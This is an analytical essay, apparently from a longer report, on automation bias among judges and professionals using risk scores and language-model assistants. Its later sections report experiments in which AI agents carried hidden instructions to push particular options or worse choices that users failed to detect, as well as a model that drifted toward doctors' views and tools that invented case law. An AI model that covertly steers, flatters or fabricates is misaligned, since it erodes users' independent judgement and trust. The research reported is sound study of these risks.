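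How much judges defer probably depends on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Judges in Kentucky could override a bail recommendation with just a phrase such as "flight risk", but judges in a court that required a written explanation would be more tempted to follow wrong advice.

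### What an override rate leaves out

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest that judges rely too much on risk scores. They note that judges often override the tools and that the tools change decisions little. Their main evidence is from Virginia, where the sentencing tool's influence shrank over time, and they think this should "assuage fears" of automation bias.

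Overrides are weak evidence for that conclusion unless we know whether the recommendations judges override are wrong. The two invented courts below each hear 1,000 cases with two possible decisions, and both use the same tool, which is right 80 per cent of the time.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of right advice (800 cases) | 120 | 280 |
| Overrides of wrong advice (200 cases) | 180 | 20 |
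| Override rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of the tool's errors caught | 90% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 86% | 54% |

Both courts override 30 per cent of recommendations, which is about how often the Dane County commissioner's unadvised decisions differed from the tool's. Court A's judges are correct 6 percentage points more often than the tool. Court B's judges reject much good advice and still accept nine out of ten of the tool's mistakes. They would do better if they chose their overrides at random, which would make 62 per cent of their decisions correct.

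The decline in Virginia has the same weakness. It shows that judges there followed the tool less often, but not whether they got better at choosing when to follow it. If most of the recommendations they stopped following were right, they kept making errors of commission and lost some of the tool's benefits.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's claim about scale is better supported. The printout in Dane County changed only about 56 decisions per 1,000, so the commissioner was not deferring to it blindly.

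Even measuring separately how often judges followed correct and incorrect advice doesn't show how much harm the tool did, because Court B's judges might have made most of the same errors without it.

### Lay people with a risk score

These figures all come from an experiment with lay people, reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). The study recruited 103 Americans online, about three quarters of whom reported having served on a jury. They read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, they saw a computer program's prediction and were told that the program was right 68 per cent of the time. They could then change their answer.

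Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 per cent, after seeing the program's answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi round this to 7 per cent and call the effect modest. But participants already agreed with the program in 72 per cent of cases, so its answer gave them no reason to change those predictions. When they disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer 23 per cent of the time.

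The figures below separate right from wrong advice. They are calculated from the paper's counts and accuracy rates.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | 3,502 | 1,648 |
| Participants right before the advice | 73% | 32% |
| Participants right after the advice | 79% | 25% |
| Net fall in disagreements with the program | 19% | 21% |

The last row is the most important. When participants disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer about a fifth of the time, whether it was right or wrong, so they showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, while copying the program every time would have raised it to 68 per cent.

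So participants deferred too little overall, but the advice still led them into about 109 additional errors in cases where the program was wrong. In those cases, they gave the program's wrong answer 68 per cent of the time before seeing the advice and 75 per cent of the time afterwards. Looking only at the final answers would therefore exaggerate how much the advice misled them.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that participants changed their minds more often when the program predicted no new crime (8.45 per cent of the time) than when it predicted one (5.7 per cent). The researchers had expected this because of the presumption of innocence. But the counts suggest it happened because participants were harsher than the program and so disagreed with its lenient predictions much more often. Disagreements fell by a net 26 per cent when the program predicted a new crime and by 18 per cent when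 it didn't, so the harsh advice was, if anything, more persuasive. In Dane County, too, recommendations of cash bail moved the commissioner more than recommendations of signature bonds.

In a follow-up, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback, far more than any judge gets, made no detectable difference to how they used the advice. Paying them for correct predictions also had no detectable effect, but paying them to follow the advice did change how they used it. Each version had only about 20 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the pattern resembles that of elected bail judges, who followed detention recommendations more just before elections, without much benefit to public safety.

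These participants had committed themselves to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Green and Chen (2019) avoided that problem by comparing online workers who saw a risk score with a separate group who did not. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the workers with the score predicted more accurately than the others but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The two designs therefore gave similar results, though neither study used judges and no one could be jailed because of a participant's mistake.

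### A machine's advice and a person's advice

Some researchers define automation bias differently, as giving a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias in 1,019 Americans who had worked in law enforcement or legal jobs. Lawyers and law students made up 42 per cent of the sample and judges only 2.8 per cent, or about 29 people.

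Kennedy and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that a defendant would commit another felony within two years, then showed them a second estimate and let them revise their own. They attributed the same second estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant, and measured the weight each participant gave it. Someone who starts at 40 per cent, sees advice of 60 per cent and ends at 45 per cent has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, a weight of 0.25.

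Most participants trusted themselves more than any adviser, with 79 per cent giving the advice a weight below one half. They gave the algorithm about 6 per cent more weight than the judge, a statistically significant difference. On a second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the difference was only 1 point and not significant. In two further experiments, participants deciding whether to issue a warrant relied more on facial recognition than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. For sentencing, participants relied on an algorithm about as much as on a judge, and they relied most on prosecutors and probation officers.

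Participants' stated opinions of algorithms poorly predicted how they used them. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing every estimate to match the algorithm's. Judges who complain about risk scores may therefore still be influenced by them, although the Pennsylvania judges who couldn't find the recommendation on the form presumably weren't.

Kennedy and colleagues take the results as a sign that professionals may come to rely on algorithms more. That's plausible, but the experiment can't show that participants rely on algorithms too much. More accurate advice deserves more weight, and the researchers did not compare how participants treated right and wrong advice.

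Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran a similar comparison in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments involved 605 and 904 people, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. None of the groups followed the algorithm significantly more than the expert.

### Selective adherence

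Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment found a different problem, selective adherence. Participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. This would let an official discriminate while appearing to follow neutral advice.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show the pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, since Dutch authorities had used an algorithm that wrongly singled out families for investigation over childcare benefits. That may be right, or the earlier finding may have been a fluke. One experiment that found the pattern and one that didn't are not enough to tell.

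Some evidence from criminal justice supports this. Green and Chen found that the risk score affected predictions about high-risk defendants differently by race, even though it reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants. The Virginia judges who relied most on their tool also made exceptions for high-scoring white defendants more often than for high-scoring Black defendants. An overall override rate would not show these differences, because a court can override 30 per cent of recommendations while giving nearly all of the lenient overrides to one group.

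Bad advice can also affect decisions people later make alone. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave participants a mock medical task and an AI system that made systematic errors. Participants who had used the system kept making the same errors when they worked without it. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI.

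If judges react the same way, a trial like Dane County's would understate the harm, because the commissioner could have repeated the tool's mistakes in the cases without a printout. Nobody has tested this with judges, and a points system may influence later decisions less than a system that labels images.

### The Loomis warnings

The best-known legal safeguard against over-reliance is a set of written warnings. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, but later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them.

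Loomis appealed, arguing that the scores had denied him due process. Writing for the state's Supreme Court, Justice Bradley (2016), in *State v. Loomis*, upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether the community can safely supervise an offender. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report containing the scores must warn the judge that:

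- the developer treats its method as a trade secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring;
- its makers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

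These warnings are useful, but they don't help a judge work out which scores are wrong. A judge who heeded every warning would give less weight to right and wrong scores alike. If the tool predicts better than the judge, giving its scores less weight makes the judge's predictions worse.

The requirement to give independent reasons is also easy to meet. Judges can usually cite a serious charge or a long record, and judges elsewhere have described citing scores for decisions they had already made. The trial judge's assurance cannot settle whether the scores mattered, since people are bad at identifying what influenced them. Bradley also cites guidance from the state's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. Courts A and B could meet that target equally easily.

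The court imposed the warnings without evidence that they work. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) later tested them on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Simpler language didn't help, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

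Participants followed the advice less often only when a much stronger intervention combined graphic warnings, feedback on each case and payment for correct answers. But they mainly stopped following it in cases where it was closer to the truth.

Judges might respond better than jurors, because they see many more cases and could learn what the warnings mean in practice. But it's hard to see how even an experienced judge would use the warnings to identify which scores are wrong. A more useful warning would name the situations in which the tool often fails, such as cases involving recent threats, which it misses because no field on the form records them.

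### Asking for a decision first

Courts could instead make judges record a provisional decision before they see the advice. A judge who has already formed a view should be harder to sway with a wrong score.

However, forming a view before seeing advice also makes judges harder to persuade when the advice is right. In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, people watched contestants on a television game show and predicted whether they would cooperate or betray each other. An algorithm predicted this considerably better than people did. Participants relied on its warnings significantly more when they saw them before the video than when they saw them afterwards. Forming their own view first therefore mostly led them to discount advice they should have taken. The clinicians who were correctly advised but kept their wrong answers had also committed to those answers before seeing the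 advice.

Whether to ask judges for a provisional decision before showing them the advice should depend on which mistake is more common in a particular court. Asking will probably help if judges accept too many wrong recommendations, but it could make things worse if they reject too many right ones, as most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done. It also wouldn't make the Loomis warnings effective, since they left bail decisions unchanged whether or not participants decided first.

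Asking judges for a provisional decision before they see the advice also records what they would have decided alone, which nearly all field data lack. That record may be more useful than the effect of asking first on any one case. A court could ask for provisional decisions in a random tenth of cases to learn how often the advice changes judges' decisions, and in which direction.

Another option is to show advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that this improved decisions more than always showing it did. A court would first have to know which cases those are, and the results from the Dane County data conflict on that point.

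### The European rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk uses under the Act include helping judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. These obligations were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

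Judges can already override a risk score, so the main addition for them is awareness. The Loomis experiment gives little reason to expect awareness to change much. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that human oversight may remain largely a formality unless people can effectively scrutinize a system's output. This seems true of risk scores too, because a judge can check whether the criminal record is accurate but not whether the forecast is.

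Testing the judges themselves would be a more direct check. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for "reliance drills", in which an organization tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A judicial college could give judges mock bail files, some with scores that a fact in the file clearly undermines, and count how many of the bad scores they catch and how many of the good ones they reject. Because the judges would know it was an exercise, they would probably do better than they do at the end of a long afternoon of real cases.

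## How does a language model's written advice affect professionals?

Unlike a risk score, a language model gives reasons for its advice, in prose that a judge could copy almost unchanged into a written decision. Most experiments on how such advice affects professionals have used doctors, data analysts and law students. They suggest that the advice can strongly influence professionals' conclusions, at least on questions where they haven't settled on a view. How much it improves their work depends heavily on how they use it, and a model's score when tested alone is a poor predictor of the improvement.

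### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The clearest evidence of influence comes from a trial that Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

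The data described a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized an advisory service for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4 per cent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions each analyst faced. A competent analyst could defend either option in each decision.

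| Decision | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick.

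On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it half the time by chance. The result is what we would expect if they followed the agent's preference in 72 per cent of the decisions and their own in the other 28 per cent, matching the agent in half of those by chance.

Many participants probably hadn't formed a view of their own. In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39 per cent, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Following a competent adviser on a question you have hardly considered isn't obviously a mistake.

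But even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option. Few of them would have switched anyway, since they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Lay people who disagreed with a program's prediction about reoffending, given without arguments, switched only 23 per cent of the time. The tasks are too different to attribute the whole gap to the agent's arguments. For instance, the question about reoffending had a right answer, while the analysts could switch without being wrong.

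When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This shows that a written justification is weak evidence of independent judgement. A judge could even meet the *Loomis* requirement to give independent reasons by repeating the model's reasons. The analysts may still have been aware of the influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and someone who is asked for reasons may see no need to say where the reasons came from.

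### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation is much less certain. When it favoured one recommendation, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make it, but the p-value was 0.069, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the agent had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time. The agent's preference also seemed to make participants 23 percentage points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, with a p-value of 0.110.

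The agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. The coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the 50 recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time, or for about ten fewer recommendations. An indirect influence is plausible because choosing yield per hectare over yield per unit of cost could move an estimate across the board's threshold and so change the recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, and it needs repeating with more people.

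The trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. IT之家 reports on experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI, and says none of these traits reliably reduced the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

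The researchers told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary assistant isn't told to do, but this difference matters less than it seems to. When they ran the agent without those instructions, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. An ordinary agent therefore also favours certain options, and they are the same for everybody who uses it. If ten analysts reached the same conclusion with its help, their opinions would look independent but wouldn't be.

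The agent also improved the work. IT之家 reports that analyses done without it took a median of 90 minutes, and 55 per cent contained serious errors of method or coding. With the agent, the median was 65 minutes and 6 per cent contained serious errors. A court using a model might likewise make fewer plain mistakes but more decisions that depend on which option the model favours. A test of accuracy would record only the drop in mistakes, because neither option in the study was wrong.

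### Doctors who had a better diagnostician on screen

Researchers have compared people using a language model with the model alone in medicine, where diagnoses can be scored. In the best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The trial used GPT-4 in late 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model couldn't have seen them in training.

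The doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored every part of each answer without knowing which group it came from. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent.

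The doctors gained hardly anything from using a model that, working alone, did far better than they did. The model's standalone score is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs on the same six cases. A researcher had also refined the prompt in advance and gave the model each case in full, while the doctors decided what to ask it.

The trial didn't test why the model's advantage disappeared. The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that neither explanation has been tested.

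### Where good advice gets lost

A larger experiment with members of the public does show where the advice was lost. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations, name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

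| Who named at least one relevant condition? | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with participants | About 69% |
| Participants using the models, final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 percentage points, happened because the models often lacked information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message left out important details in 16. This means that *a* in the earlier identity had fallen before the participant received any advice. The same thing happened in *ChatBench*, where online workers wrote their own questions.

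The second drop was larger. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, participants included one in their final answer at most about half the time. Picking out a relevant condition was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of them were right. Participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing among these suggestions, since 38.7 per cent of the conditions in their final answers were right.

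The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases. No group using a model did so in more than 44.2 per cent of cases, and none differed significantly from the control group.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right. Simulated patients, played by another language model, weren't a good substitute for people either. They named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios from the real participants. Testing a courtroom tool on simulated judges could mislead its developer in the same way.

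The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models are much more capable. They may also be better at asking for missing details, which would reduce the first drop. Professionals should also do better than the public because they know which details matter, such as a patient's symptoms or the facts of a court case. But the trial with GPT-4 suggests that knowing the subject isn't enough to close the gap.

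### Closing the gap without a better model

A later trial nearly closed the gap by changing how doctors used the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same format and scoring with 70 doctors and a customized version of GPT-4. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the system. The model gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed. Some doctors saw the model's opinion first, and others had to answer before seeing it.

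| Average or median score | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the model | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with the model | 76% | 85% (model first) or 82% (doctor first) |
| Model alone | 92% | 87% |

(The abstract of the second paper gives the model's score as 90 per cent.)

The model in the second trial scored no higher alone than the one in the first, yet doctors gained 7 to 10 percentage points from it, compared with 2 in the first trial. Anyone using the standalone scores to predict which doctors would do better would have got the order wrong. The two trials had different participants and graders, so the sizes of the gains aren't closely comparable. The baseline also came from the initial answers of the doctors who answered first, so some of their improvement may reflect a second look at the case.

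Everett and colleagues' trial is also relevant to whether judges should record a provisional decision before seeing advice. Some doctors saw the model's opinion before answering, and others answered first. Overall, the order made no significant difference. But doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. Answering first may have made the other doctors reluctant to change their answers, as it seems to have done with risk scores.

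Another reason may be that the model leaned towards what the doctors already thought, which a points system doesn't do. The doctors who answered first pasted their own answers into the model along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. A model that leans towards the user's view makes errors more like the user's, and is much less able to correct the user's mistakes. A judge who describes a case to a model and adds a tentative conclusion could cause the same problem. It would be safer to get the model's assessment without mentioning the conclusion, then compare the two.

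A language model's advice can help professionals even without a special workflow. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing patients' care. Those with the ordinary version of GPT-4 scored about 6 percentage points higher than those without it. This kind of help may suit questions with several acceptable answers better than diagnosis, because a doctor can add a good suggestion to a plan without removing anything from it.

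Training might help too, though the evidence is weaker. Doctors in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* made better decisions on test cases when they used AI after a course on it. The study compared volunteers before and after the course and included only those who finished both tests, so the improvement could have come from access to the AI, practice with the test or the participants' enthusiasm.

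Higher average scores don't rule out over-reliance. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art language model gave them wrong advice.

### Law students and invented cases

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The model made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most.

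Newer tools produced better results in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025). Upper-level law students completed six tasks with o1-preview (an early OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering), with Vincent AI (a legal tool that searches for sources and bases its answer on them) or with no AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by about 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview and 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent AI.

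The tools differed in how often the students' work contained invented material, such as nonexistent cases. Work done with o1-preview had deeper analysis but also contained some invented material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much as work done without AI. An average quality score can hide this difference, which matters more in court than in most offices because a single invented precedent can undermine an otherwise good decision.

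Professionals who use AI to get more done can end up understanding less of their work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who took a company's data science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less. The sample is very small, but this trade-off should worry any court that adopts a drafting tool mainly to clear a backlog.

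The students in both legal trials wrote documents rather than deciding cases, so their results are better evidence about clerks who draft memos than about the judges who read them.

### What written reasons do

Reasons ought to help people judge advice, since a bad argument can expose a bad conclusion. Experiments show that this happens only sometimes.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI's answers on tasks that included law school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the answers, whether right or wrong, and didn't make the person and AI together more accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. In the identity, explanations that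 increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers raise *p* and lower *q*.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. When a maze was difficult, an explanation that was easy to check made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Tracing a marked route to see whether it runs into a wall takes much less effort than solving a large maze.

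The difference is probably whether an explanation makes the answer easier to check or only more convincing. Links to the case file, like those in the tool for reviewing default judgments, make checking easier, but a paragraph on why one measure of productivity is better than another gives the reader nothing similar to look up.

The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors diagnosed radiology cases with help from GPT-4 in several formats. A step-by-step account of the model's reasoning led to more accurate diagnoses than an answer alone or a list of alternative diagnoses. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to show people alternatives, because a radiologist can compare each step with the image, which makes a step-by-step account easier to check than most legal arguments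 about how to exercise discretion.

People are also poor at noticing when reasons have misled them. In a September 2026 experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people advice on ordinary financial and emotional problems. Some got it from an AI with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, which raised their odds of preferring one roughly five to eight times. Yet in the financial scenarios, 87 per cent of those who used the basic version of the misleading adviser called it helpful, as did 79 per cent of those whose adviser also used established persuasion techniques, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. Judges' satisfaction with a tool would therefore be weak evidence that its advice was good.

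The agent in Anthropic's trial was not told to mislead and stayed honest. It influenced users by arguing for only one option and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might choose the other. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Making the case for each option seems more promising for legal questions with two defensible answers, since it gives the reader both arguments to weigh. Asking for the user's view first has a drawback, because Everett and colleagues found that doctors who answered first made less use of good advice.

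Neither idea would replace checking the sources. But a clerk who checks every citation in a model's memo will catch an invented case and still miss a sound argument that the model left out.

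## What happened when working judges were given a language model?

In 2024 and 2025, researchers gave a language model to more than a thousand trial judges in Pakistan. This seems to be the only large randomized trial of such a tool with working judges. Judges who took a course on the tool used it much more than judges who only got access. Districts with more trained judges appear to have closed more cases, though that estimate is much less certain than it looks. The trial did not measure whether the judges' decisions were right.

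### JudgeGPT and the three groups

Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and about 1.9 million cases were pending in its district courts in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

When a judge types a request, a search engine looks through 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. It divides them into passages of several hundred words, ranks the passages by how well their keywords match the request, and gives the top ten to the model. The model answers using those passages and what it learned in training. Its footnotes link to the passages so the judge can open and check them.

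This should make invented cases easier to catch. It helps less with omissions, because a relevant precedent that uses different words from the search may never reach the model.

The researchers enrolled 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, from 118 districts. Each took one of two courses of six evening lectures. The targeted course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its answers against the sources. The generic course covered technology and law, including the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

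| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Course began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 487 | Yes | Targeted | March 2024 |
| Targeted training | 492 | Yes | Targeted | September 2024 |
| Targeted training | 218 | Yes | Targeted | February 2025 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Generic | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Generic | February 2025 |

The targeted training went to 1,197 judges. Mehmood and colleagues describe a single randomized trial with three arms, but the plan they registered in October 2024, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), suggests a different design. According to the plan, the first 979 judges signed up in February 2024, and the researchers randomly gave 487 of them access in March and the other 492 access in September. If so, none of those 979 judges could have been in the generic or control group. Most of the targeted group would then have signed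 up earlier than the judges the paper compares them with, and may have been keener on AI.

The groups looked similar in age, experience and workload at the start, which supports comparing them. But the most reliable comparison is between the 218 judges in the last targeted group and the judges who started at the same time.

### What training changed

Judges with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, which had no access to JudgeGPT, while judges with generic training sent about 25 more. This roughly eightfold difference overstates the effect of the targeted training, because most of that group had the tool for longer. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, and those with generic training fewer than 50. Targeted training therefore probably raised use at least fourfold compared with generic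 training.

Some of this use was for the targeted course, which set five assignments that required judges to use AI. The organizers also promised a trip to a symposium in Zurich to the most engaged 1 per cent of participants in all the courses. But many judges were still using the tool months after their lectures ended, so coursework can't explain all of their use.

Both groups had the same model, so a standalone test of it could not have shown that one group would use it four times as much as the other.

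Use of JudgeGPT also declined, as it did with Virginia's sentencing tool. The number of people who logged in at least once during the month fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 with accounts. Some judges may have moved to newer commercial models.

About 55 per cent of judges in the control group said afterwards that they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training raised that share by 13 percentage points. When Mehmood and colleagues counted only the 218 judges in the last targeted group, the increase was about 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The trial therefore compares judges given JudgeGPT and a course with judges using whatever tools they already had, which for many was presumably an ordinary chatbot.

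### Did courts close more cases?

Pakistan's court records count closed cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare districts where higher and lower shares of judges had started targeted training in March 2024. In the median district, where about 20 per cent of judges had started the training, they estimate that courts closed 1,848 more cases a year than with no trained judges. That is 6.3 per cent of the 29,200 cases closed each year in the average district.

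The records cover only one year after the first judges got the tool. They end in December 2024, two months before the generic and control groups began, so this result doesn't compare the trial's three groups or show the effect of access without targeted training.

The researchers also did not randomize the districts. They randomly chose which volunteers got access early, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. A district with an energetic senior judge might have had more volunteers and cleared its backlog faster anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between districts with high and low shares before the trial. But in 2024, courts nationwide closed 5.0 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023, and the number of criminal cases they closed rose by about 80 per cent. Even if the estimate is right, the 487 judges would account for only about a seventh of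 that increase. Whatever caused the rest could easily have affected some districts more than others.

The data also seem to have a problem. A share of judges can't be greater than 1, but the paper's summary statistics list a maximum of 48. They also list a standard deviation of 4.9, while the text gives 0.20. If the analysis included the impossible values, a few districts could have largely determined the result.

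The estimate's precision suggests that this happened. The reported margin of error on the 1,848 cases is about 235 either way. If the shares had a standard deviation of 0.20 and all districts were equally noisy, the margin implied by the paper's other figures would be roughly 3,500, and the result would be indistinguishable from zero.

Two of the paper's checks are more encouraging. The estimate stays positive when the researchers leave out any one region. It also stays positive when they replace the share of judges trained with the logarithm of the number trained. This gives extreme values less influence, but the 95 per cent confidence interval then just reaches zero.

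The size of the effect is also hard to believe. By the paper's calculation, each trained judge closed 38.5 more cases a month, an increase of a third. From March to August 2024, when almost no one outside the first group had the tool, the average account holder had about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT. Each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra closed cases. The true effect is probably smaller, although a gain this large isn't impossible, because many cases are simple and a judge can reuse a good template.

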